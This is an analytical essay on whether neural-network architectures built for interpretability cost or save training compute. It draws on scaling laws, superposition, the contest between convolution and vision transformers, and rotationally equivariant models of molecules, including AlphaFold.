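# Do Architectures Built for Interpretability Make AI Models More Capable?

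## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Engineers choose the network's architecture, the fixed design that specifies how many layers it has, how they connect and what operations they perform. Since nobody chooses the weights, even the people who built a large language model (a network trained to predict text) cannot simply look up why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out what a model computes and why, and also the name of the research that tries to increase it.

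Most of that research is post hoc: researchers train a model in the ordinary way and look for explanations afterwards. In a smaller line of work, researchers impose an architectural constraint before training. This restriction rules out some computations the network could otherwise have learned, and researchers hope that what it learns instead is easier to follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this interpretability by design in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their examples include forcing most weights to zero and replacing the network's basic operations with ones that are easier to analyse.

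Do such constraints also make models more efficient or more capable? A constraint can help training even though the unrestricted network could do everything the constrained one can. Training never finds the best network an architecture allows. It finds a decent one with limited data and computing power ("compute"), and a constraint that removes mostly useless options can reduce how much of these the search needs. A helpful constraint of this kind is a structural prior, an assumption about the problem built into the design.

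The answer affects who will adopt interpretable architectures. If an interpretable model needs more compute to reach the same performance, someone must value interpretability enough to justify the extra compute, perhaps a developer worried about safety or a regulator, and competitors who don't design for interpretability will have an advantage. If designing for interpretability saves compute, developers will adopt it as they would any other efficiency gain. It may then also lead to more capable models sooner, which people who wanted interpretability for safety may not welcome.

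Arguments that interpretability "pays for itself" often run together three different stories:

- Developers adopt the constraint itself, because models built with it perform better or cost less.
- Somebody studies an ordinary model, learns how some part of it works, and uses the finding to design a different architecture.
- Engineers adopt a design purely for efficiency, and researchers later notice that it is easier to understand.

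Only the adoption of legibility as a design constraint would show that building for it is worthwhile. If a finding inspires a faster design, the research was useful, but the new design may be just as opaque as the old one. An efficient design may also happen to be legible, in which case its successor may well not be.

### How a transformer works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a "residual stream", a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. The final vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer. The model uses it to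 compute a probability for each possible next token.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, also called an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" from the current token and compares it with "keys" computed from the tokens so far. It turns the matches into proportions that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. The MLP then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of this longer list are called neurons. A second matrix then brings the list back to the original length.

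Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, neurons are a natural place to look for meaning. The residual stream has no such natural units, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would produce a model that behaves identically.

Elhage and colleagues also remark that the form of a computation that people find easiest to read is probably not the form that runs fastest. They rewrote attention in a form that made small models intelligible but would be too slow to be practical. This is weak evidence that legibility conflicts with performance, because an analyst can rewrite a model on paper and still run the fast version.

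### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that pass through the network on a given input. Monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one concept, seem to be rare in language models, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. This makes the models harder to interpret than if every feature had its own neuron, when labelling the neurons would largely be enough.

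Elhage, Hume and colleagues offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate some interference between them. This is called superposition. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a tiny network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was present on every input, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

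In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the two features further away. ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a constant removes the small positive ones but also shrinks the true values a little. The remaining errors arise when several features occur together, which rare features seldom do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas a purely linear readout always misses at least half of the variation in each.

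Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues note that such mixed neurons arise without superposition when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. So a constraint could remove superposition and still leave neurons that nobody can label.

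If the hypothesis is right, it is the best reason to expect more legible models to perform worse. In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but the error went up. They expected performance to suffer greatly in real models, because language models represent many things that rarely appear in text. They gave themselves as an example, since their names presumably make up far fewer than one token in a million. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, similarly describes superposition as a way to represent more concepts with limited compute, and reports that attempts to engineer monosemantic models had been difficult.

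Elhage and colleagues themselves found a gap in this argument, which is that the scarce resource is compute rather than neurons. In a dense model, more neurons mean more compute, because every neuron requires arithmetic on every token whether or not it is active. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, so it can have many more neurons for about the same amount of arithmetic. In the extreme case where inactive neurons required no compute, one could split each mixed neuron into several dedicated ones without adding compute, and the benefits of superposition would probably no longer outweigh its interference. This was a conjecture from toy models, and they said it was unclear how close real hardware could come to that extreme.

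### The bitter lesson

The history of AI gives a broader reason for pessimism. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that methods that use ever more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that incorporated knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded from these cases that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then stalls, and an approach based on search and learning eventually overtakes it. He argued that researchers make this mistake because they work as if compute were fixed, when it grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical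 project.

An interpretability constraint may meet the same fate, particularly if it forces a network to use concepts people already have. Sutton warned specifically against "building in how we think we think".

However, his own examples include much built-in structure. He wrote that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. But convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, is itself an assumption about images that engineers built in, although the vision transformer later worked with fewer such assumptions. Attention is built in too. Training determines what an attention head responds to, but designers chose the rule that tokens exchange information through weighted averages. So the lesson must be that some structure stops helping as compute grows, not that all structure does. The essay is a set of chosen episodes and offers little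 help in predicting which structure that will be.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) addresses this more directly with experiments on over 100 models, which used ten architectures and ranged from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The ordinary transformer was not the best at every size, but it gained the most from additional compute. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, was slightly better at the smallest size (a loss of 2.45 against 2.47) and worse at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, improved by about 3% between two of the sizes, while the ordinary transformer improved by about 8%. These architectures were not testing interpretability constraints, and all the models trained for the same number of steps, which may not suit them equally. Still,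 the results are roughly what Sutton would predict for most departures from a general design.

### What a constraint costs in compute

Comparisons like these usually rely on pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, which is an imperfect measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Tay and colleagues found architectures that matched others on pretraining loss but did badly on language tasks. What counts as a good loss also changes over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times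 faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

Loss falls with training compute C in a fairly regular way:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

E is the irreducible loss, the part due to the unpredictability of text itself. The rest is the reducible loss, and the scaling exponent γ measures how fast it falls as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates E at 1.9 and γ at 0.093 for small modern transformers, so doubling the compute removes about 6% of the reducible loss.

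Now suppose that a constraint multiplies the reducible loss by k and leaves γ alone. To get back to the loss of an unconstrained model trained with compute C, the constrained model needs compute C′ such that k·A·C′^(−γ) = A·C^(−γ). Solving for the ratio gives the compute multiplier:

C′/C = k^(1/γ)

Because γ is small, 1/γ is large, so making up for a small loss in quality takes substantially more compute. With γ = 0.05, offsetting a 2% higher reducible loss takes about 1.5 times the compute. That value of γ is on the low side. The other studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite put it between 0.092 and 0.154, which means less extra compute is needed.

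| Increase in reducible loss | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.093 | γ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5× | 1.24× | 1.14× |
| 5% | 2.7× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 10% | 6.7× | 2.8× | 1.9× |

Published results are easy to misread because papers usually report total loss. If the total is 2.9 and 1.9 of that is irreducible, a 2% increase in the reducible part raises the total by 0.02, or 0.7%. The multiplier counts arithmetic operations, not money, so a design poorly suited to existing chips can cost more than its multiplier suggests. Because compute budgets grow each year, a multiplier can also be expressed as the time budgets take to grow by that factor.

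A constraint could also change the exponent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the relevant contrast, between improvements worth the same at every compute budget and improvements worth more as budgets grow. Say that at some reference budget C₀ the constrained model has k times the reducible loss, but that its exponent is higher by d. At a larger budget C the ratio of the two losses is k·(C/C₀)^(−d), which falls to one when

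C/C₀ = k^(1/d)

Beyond that point the constrained model is ahead. With k = 1.1 and d = 0.01, it overtakes at about 14,000 times the reference compute. This crossover point is extremely sensitive to d. It falls to about 120 times the reference compute when d is 0.02, and rises to about 190 million times when d is 0.005, which is out of reach in practice.

Changes in the exponent happen but seem to be uncommon. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for the LSTM, the older design that processed text one token at a time. In their smallest comparisons, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, it would need 352 times as much as an early-style transformer. By contrast, undoing four standard improvements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its exponent. A reasonable starting guess is therefore that an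 interpretability constraint will multiply the compute needed by a fixed factor, though the findings of Tay and colleagues suggest some risk that it will lower the exponent.

These cases are hard to distinguish with small experiments. If a constraint doesn't affect loss at the reference budget but lowers the exponent by 0.01, the constrained model's reducible loss is only 5% higher than the ordinary model's after a hundredfold increase in compute. Poor tuning can easily produce a difference of that size. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with and without a setting recommended in earlier work and got losses of 6.5 and 5.9, a difference of about 15% in reducible loss. But after a millionfold increase in compute, the same 0.01 means that the ordinary model needs only between a quarter and a sixteenth of the constrained model's compute to reach the same loss, depending on γ.

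Their own extrapolation shows how fragile such projections are. The models had at most 29 million weights. Although the fitted exponents had very narrow statistical error bars, changing the gap between them by a quarter moved the estimated total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 from 3,360 times to as little as 485 times or as much as 35,860 times.

Tuning also favours ordinary transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to train them at each size. A new constrained design gets a few weeks of attention, so part of its measured handicap may come from researchers' inexperience with it. A constraint that seems not to reduce capability in a small model may reduce it substantially in a large one. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of designs that do worse in small experiments but would do better if scaled up.

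## Convolution and vision transformers

For most of the 2010s, nearly every strong image model relied on convolution, the best-known structural prior in machine learning. The vision transformer, which has much less built-in structure, overtook it after 2020. Later comparisons using similar amounts of compute make it less clear that this shift is an example of the bitter lesson.

### What convolution builds in

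A digital image is a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, such as a 3 by 3 square of weights, over this grid. At each position, it multiplies each of the nine pixels under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the results. The output is a new grid, called a feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, describes how early layers respond to edges and simple textures, while deeper layers respond to parts of objects.

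Convolution is based on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels should be combined first and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. For example, Robinson (2026) notes in *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* that a person in the upper-left corner of a picture would still be a person in the bottom-right corner. Because every position uses the same weights, shifting the image shifts the feature map.

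These assumptions save an enormous number of weights. Take a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and a layer whose output maps have the same size (ignoring the edges of the image):

| Layer | Input to each output value | Weights, one map | Weights, 64 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all 1,024 pixels | 1,048,576 | 67,108,864 |
| Local, separate weights at each position | 9 pixels | 9,216 | 589,824 |
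| Convolution | 9 pixels | 9 | 576 |

A fully connected layer could learn to do what the convolution does, by setting most weights to zero and making the rest identical at every position. But it would have to learn this from examples that show each pattern in many places. The drawback of convolution is that distant parts of the image cannot interact in a single layer. After 15 layers of 3 by 3 filters, an output value still depends on a window only 31 pixels wide, unless the network shrinks the grid along the way, as most do.

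### What a vision transformer leaves out

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied an ordinary transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Its model, ViT, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The model uses a learned matrix to turn this list into a vector, adds a learned vector for the patch's position, and then processes the patches like tokens of text.

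In a vision transformer, any patch can exchange information with any other in the first layer. Some structure remains, since cutting the image into patches keeps neighbouring pixels together and every patch passes through the same matrices. But the position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are adjacent.

The vision transformer learned much of the spatial structure of images by itself. After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the early layers attended only to a small area around each patch. This was less common in hybrid models, where convolutional layers had already processed the image, so these heads were probably doing a similar job to convolution. Giving the model two-dimensional positions from the start made no real difference (64.0% accuracy, against 64.2% with a simple numbering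 of the patches).

### The 2020 comparison

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained both ViTs and the standard convolutional networks of the time, ResNets, on labelled photos. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them a little further on the task of interest. The three pretraining sets were ImageNet, with 1.3 million photos in a thousand classes; a larger version of ImageNet, with 14 million photos; and Google's private JFT-300M, with 303 million.

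When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the ResNets outperformed the vision transformers, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. ViT-Large reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and ViT-Base reached 77.9%. With pretraining on JFT-300M, ViT-Large rose to 87.1% and ViT-Base to 84.2%, and the transformers overtook the ResNets. Pretraining on random subsets of JFT showed roughly where the crossover lies. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

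The best earlier ResNet took 9,900 core-days to train on Google's TPU chips, while a slightly more accurate ViT took 680. But the two also differed in training schedule and other settings, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge. In their more controlled study, transformers matched the average score of ResNets on five datasets with a quarter to half as much compute.

Among the small models in that study, a ViT and a ResNet both scored 80.7% on ImageNet, but the ResNet used 1.7 times as much compute. Among the large models, a ViT scored 87.1% and a ResNet 87.2%, with the ResNet using 2.1 times as much compute. The ResNet's disadvantage hardly grew over a roughly thirtyfold range of compute, which looks more like a fixed compute multiplier than a worse scaling exponent. However, two pairs of models on one benchmark are weak evidence.

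### Better convolutional networks

Part of the transformers' advantage came from how people trained them. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Before changing the architecture, they trained it for 300 passes over the data instead of 90, with a newer optimiser and heavier distortion of the training images. This raised accuracy to 78.8%.

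They then changed the design step by step, borrowing from Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and so brings back some of convolution's locality. They widened the network and used filters that each process a single channel. They also enlarged the filters to 7 by 7 and removed most of the nonlinear functions, and that removal alone added 0.7 points. The result, ConvNeXt, contains no attention and reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for a Swin model that does the same amount of arithmetic. Nearly half of the total gain over the old ResNet came from the training recipe.

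The training recipe mattered for transformers too. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient architectures, describes how the DeiT project addressed ViT's need for large datasets with a new training scheme, in which the transformer also learned to imitate a convolutional network. With DeiT-III, a model of ViT-Base's size reached 85.0% using only ImageNet, seven points more than in 2020 at the same fine-tuning resolution and with little change to the architecture. The original gap between ViTs and ResNets on this dataset was only a few points, so transformers' apparent need for huge datasets was partly a result of the 2020 recipe.

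ConvNeXt left the largest scales open. Liu and colleagues pretrained on at most 14 million images, well short of the 90 million at which the transformer was clearly ahead in the earlier experiment. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, filled this gap with NFNets, a purely convolutional family from 2021, which they pretrained on about 4 billion labelled images. Loss fell smoothly with compute. They compared their best model with published transformers, after estimating what those would have taken on the same chips:

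| Model | Design | Pretraining, core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The match isn't perfect, because the transformers had seen a somewhat smaller dataset and Smith and colleagues had optimised NFNets for this generation of chip. Their estimates imply that on the previous generation, the NFNet would have needed around 10–20% more time than the two comparable transformers. That is still far less than the factor of two to four found in 2020, which I would attribute mostly to the older ResNet baseline.

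### Which design leads now

Transformers lead among the largest general-purpose image models. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of Meta models built around a ViT with 6.7 billion weights, trained on unlabeled images. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image encoders in prominent vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL still use essentially the 2020 ViT design.

Medium-sized vision transformers and convolutional networks are close in accuracy. Wang and colleagues updated ViT with improvements from language models and trained it on ImageNet alone. With 22 million weights, it reached 82.2% accuracy, against 82.1% for ConvNeXt with 29 million. Their large version reached 86.0%, against 85.5% for ConvNeXt, but did almost twice as much arithmetic per image. The ConvNeXt figures were also four years old, so the comparison is between a newly tuned transformer and a convolutional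 network that nobody had retuned.

The *DINOv3* family allows a more even comparison, because Meta distilled the large ViT into smaller models of both kinds, training each to imitate its outputs. These are the scores at a resolution of 512 pixels:

| Student | Weights | Billions of operations per image | ImageNet (cleaned labels) | ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures etc.) | ADE20k (labelling every pixel) |
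|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 198M | 152 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 47.8 |
| ViT-B | 86M | 216 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 51.8 |
| ViT-L | 300M | 721 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 54.9 |

ConvNeXt-L classifies whole images at least as well as ViT-B and uses less computation, though it has more than twice as many weights. It is clearly worse at labelling individual pixels. The teacher was a transformer, which may have made it harder for the convolutional students to imitate than for the transformer students.

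Other recent results depend heavily on the task. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) reports that the same ConvNeXt-L beat a *DINOv3* transformer four times its size at spotting changes between satellite images. On the abstract puzzles of the ARC benchmark, *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) found that transformers beat convolutional U-Nets at all three sizes tested. In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), a model's pretraining method predicted its score better than its size did. A transformer with 840 million weights, pretrained without labels, scored 74.7%, while a Swin with 3 billion weights, pretrained with labels, scored 66.1%.

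Convolution compares best with attention when data or computing power is scarce. P and Sethi, in *Which Backbone to Use*, fine-tuned small pretrained models on limited medical, astronomical and satellite data, and those with attention tended to do worse than the convolutional ones. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared two object detectors, each with about 95 million weights, on aerial photos. The convolutional detector scored 11 points higher on one dataset, and the gap was smaller on a larger dataset.

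On phones, engineers often combine convolution and attention. Maniadis Metaxas, Bulat and colleagues (2026), in *UltraViT*, timed different kinds of layer on a mobile device. They chose convolution for the early stages, where the grid is large and attention between all positions is slow, and full attention for the last stage, where the grid is small. But engineers don't always choose convolution for these devices. Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, used a plain ViT-B to showcase their on-device models.

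### A handicap, or just unnecessary?

One explanation for convolution's decline is that, with enough data, a network does better without its assumptions. Another is that the assumptions merely became unnecessary, and that training methods and hardware then determined which design people used.

The smallest hybrid that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained reached 84.9% on ImageNet, beating a pure transformer that had used twice as much compute and got 84.2%. Their largest hybrid used 6% more compute than a pure transformer and tied with it at 87.1%. At scale, convolution no longer gave the hybrid an advantage but did not appear to harm it either, as one would expect if the prior supplies information that a large dataset also contains. The hybrid in *CoAtNet* (2021) gives an idea of how much data that can be, since it equalled the best ViT of 2020, which had needed a dataset 23 times larger.

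A hybrid can use attention to get around convolution's limits. NFNets had no attention, so their result matters more, and it too suggests that the prior did no noticeable harm.

There are also good reasons to choose transformers even when convolutional networks perform equally well. Much of modern pretraining involves hiding parts of the input and training the model to fill them in. A transformer can leave the hidden patches out of its sequence, but an ordinary convolution needs a complete grid. *ConvNeXt V2* (2023) notes that this kind of training had been difficult for convolutional networks, and uses sparse convolutions that process only the visible parts. Robinson also credits infrastructure inherited from language models, including FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention. Smith and colleagues mention the convenience of using similar components for text and images.

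So "unnecessary" seems the better explanation, at least for classifying images at the scales that Smith and colleagues reached. That explanation is less certain elsewhere. Results from the *DINOv3* students suggest that convolution may be a real disadvantage for pixel-level tasks, but there is no convolutional counterpart to their teacher that would settle the matter.

### What carries over to interpretability

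Nobody designed convolution to make networks interpretable. Zeiler and Fergus, among others, found ways to display what its filters respond to, but a convolutional network still contains millions of learned weights. Convolution's success is therefore evidence only about how constraints in general fare as compute and data grow, not about whether interpretability helps performance.

Convolution is a favourable example because its assumptions are largely true of images, and networks without them learned something similar anyway. A constraint chosen for interpretability may have no such basis. If it rules out computations that an unconstrained network would find useful, more data won't restore the lost capability. I therefore expect most interpretability constraints to hold up less well over time than convolution did, unless they match some real structure in the data.

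An architectural constraint may not be widely adopted even if it doesn't reduce capability. Convolutional networks roughly matched transformers at equal compute but still lost their place as the default, because pretraining methods and fast software had been designed for attention. An interpretable language model that only matches an ordinary transformer would face the same problem, though it would have better prospects if it could reuse the transformer's existing software. Convolution kept its advantage mainly in small models and on small datasets. A similar niche would be of limited use to people who want interpretability for safety, since they worry most about the largest models.

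## Rotational symmetry in models of molecules

The assumptions behind convolution are only roughly true of images. For example, sky is usually at the top of a photo, so position carries some meaning. Physics allows a stricter test of built-in structure because some of its symmetries are exact. Rotating a molecule in empty space does not change how its atoms interact, so rotational symmetry should remain a useful structural prior as compute grows, if any does.

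Most of the models in this section predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Chemists can calculate both from quantum mechanics, but only slowly, so they train networks on calculated examples and use the networks in simulations.

### What equivariance requires

In a water molecule with its oxygen atom at the origin, one hydrogen atom might be at (1.1, 0), measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). This bond is a little too long, so a force of, say, (−2, 0) in some unit pulls the hydrogen back towards the oxygen. If the molecule is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, the hydrogen moves to (0, 1.1) and the force on it must become (0, −2), while the energy must stay the same.

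A function f is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way:

f(Rx) = R·f(x) for every rotation R

An ordinary network offers no such guarantee, because (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1) are different inputs. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) point out in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* that even ReLU breaks the rule, since it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (−2, 0) into (0, 0) but leaves (2, 0), the same vector after a half turn, unchanged.

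One simple way to guarantee equivariance is to compute the force on atom i as

f_i = Σ_j w(d_ij)·(x_i − x_j)

Here x_i is the atom's position, d_ij is its distance from atom j, and w is a function that the network learns. Rotating the molecule doesn't change the distances, so w gives the same values. The differences x_i − x_j rotate with the molecule, and so does their weighted sum. In the water example (ignoring the other hydrogen), w(1.1) needs to be about −1.8, which gives (−2, 0) in the first orientation and (0, −2) in the second. The sum would rotate with the molecule for any other function w too.

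This formula ignores the angles between bonds, so practical designs include more geometric information. Some also feed angles to the network. In others, the activations are vectors, or higher-order tensors that capture finer directional detail, and every operation has to be consistent with how these rotate. A layer can multiply a whole vector by a number that doesn't depend on orientation, instead of applying ReLU to each coordinate.

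An ordinary network can instead learn the symmetry approximately through data augmentation, which here means training on randomly rotated copies of each example, with the forces rotated to match. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate that this takes about 20,000 orientations. They assume that shifts of about 0.1 Å matter and that the relevant neighbours are up to 4 Å away, so covering a sphere of that radius takes 4π·4²/0.1² orientations. This is feasible, particularly since large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

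By the same calculation, a network would need 30! copies (more than 10³²) to learn that the order in which 30 neighbouring atoms are listed doesn't matter. Most models that drop rotational symmetry therefore still build in this symmetry. But counting copies probably exaggerates the difficulty. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer learned this symmetry through training.

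### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is the best-known case of a developer dropping built-in geometry. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of the field's blind assessment by a wide margin. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method.

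Its main network builds a table of relations between pairs of amino acids. A structure module turns this table into three-dimensional positions, treating each amino acid as a rigid body with its own location and orientation. Attention between amino acids depends partly on points that the module places in each amino acid's local coordinate frame, and its result stays the same when the whole protein is rotated. The module then shifts and rotates each body relative to that body's own frame, which makes the complete update equivariant.

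AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model. During training, this model receives atom coordinates with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. It works on raw coordinates, without local frames or equivariant operations, and training includes random rotations and shifts. According to a 2024 review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, the redesign removed almost everything people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

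Abramson and colleagues gave several reasons:

- They had already found that removing most of the old module's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly.
- Frames and angles designed for amino acids become awkward when the input can be any molecule.
- AlphaFold 2 needed carefully tuned penalties to keep its structures chemically plausible, whereas a diffusion model produces sharp local detail even when it is uncertain about the overall arrangement.
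- They found that the architecture didn't require rotational equivariance, so they left it out for simplicity.

The new system was more accurate than its predecessor, including on proteins, but the main network and the training data had changed too. The diffusion model tended to predict structure in parts of proteins that have none, and Abramson and colleagues countered this by training it partly on predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2. The paper shows that a leading system can do without the prior, but it doesn't show how much the prior would have helped, because it doesn't report an equivariant AlphaFold 3 for comparison.

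### Controlled comparisons

A prior can save data, meaning that the model needs fewer distinct examples, or compute, meaning that it needs fewer operations even when examples are unlimited. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, measured both on a simulated physics task. Between three and ten rigid objects fall and collide, and the model predicts their next positions from two earlier snapshots. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and fitted these curves:

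- ordinary: L = 1.03·C^(−0.268)
- equivariant: L = 0.14·C^(−0.236)

The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget. The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)) to match it. The confidence intervals for the two exponents relating loss to compute overlap, so the results do not clearly show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with compute. If the central estimates were exactly right, the ordinary transformer would overtake the equivariant model at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested.

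These are theoretical operation counts. The equivariant transformer used the chips less efficiently, and models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time. A difference that large could cancel most of a thirteenfold saving in operations.

Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. When examples were few and repeated thousands of times, the equivariant model did far better than the plain transformer, but augmentation closed the gap. When no example was repeated, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model still did better. So in this task, augmentation made up for scarce data but did not save compute as equivariance did.

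Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect on real molecular data. They trained four kinds of network once through 34 million molecules, assuming an irreducible loss of zero:

| Network | How it handles geometry | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Loss removed by 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw relative positions | 0.142 | 0.31 | 28% |
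| EGNN | equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 0.39 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 44% |
| eSEN | equivariant, using higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 0.75 | 60% |

Because the exponents are so far apart, the gap widens quickly as compute increases. At 10¹⁸ operations, the fitted curves put eSEN's loss at an eighth of the unconstrained network's. The ordering was the same when they measured training time instead of operations. Augmentation again helped only when data was scarce. When training used 1% of the dataset, repeated 100 times, augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting and restored its original exponent of about 0.14, but the gap with eSEN kept widening.

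Symmetry does not explain the whole difference. EGNN respects rotations exactly, yet its exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's than to eSEN's. Most of the improvement is between networks that all respect the symmetry but differ in how much geometric detail they can represent. The baseline was also weak. It was a basic network that passes messages between neighbouring atoms, and it got worse when made deeper. It was used because ordinary transformers had proved unstable in this setup. Every model had to fit on a single GPU.

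### Large models in 2026

The largest unconstrained models are not far behind, as they should be if their disadvantage grew that fast. Bigi and colleagues trained a model with 730 million weights and no built-in rotational symmetry on three large collections of materials. On a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN. On a separate set of molecules, they trained a smaller version for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, which they estimate took about the same compute. The smaller version had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. Kreiman and colleagues likewise found that a transformer with a billion weights was competitive with eSEN at equal training compute, at least on some measures. In its early layers, attention fell off at around 6–12 Å, the range at which engineers usually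 cut off interactions by hand, much as vision transformers learned to attend locally.

Equivariant models haven't fallen behind either. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one with 32 million weights on up to 113 million structures from the same three collections. Its error in predicting thermal conductivity was 0.129, against 0.119 for the unconstrained model of Bigi and colleagues. Better software had made training 5 to 10 times faster, so earlier equivariant models were slow to train partly because their code was immature. But accuracy began to level off at the largest model size.

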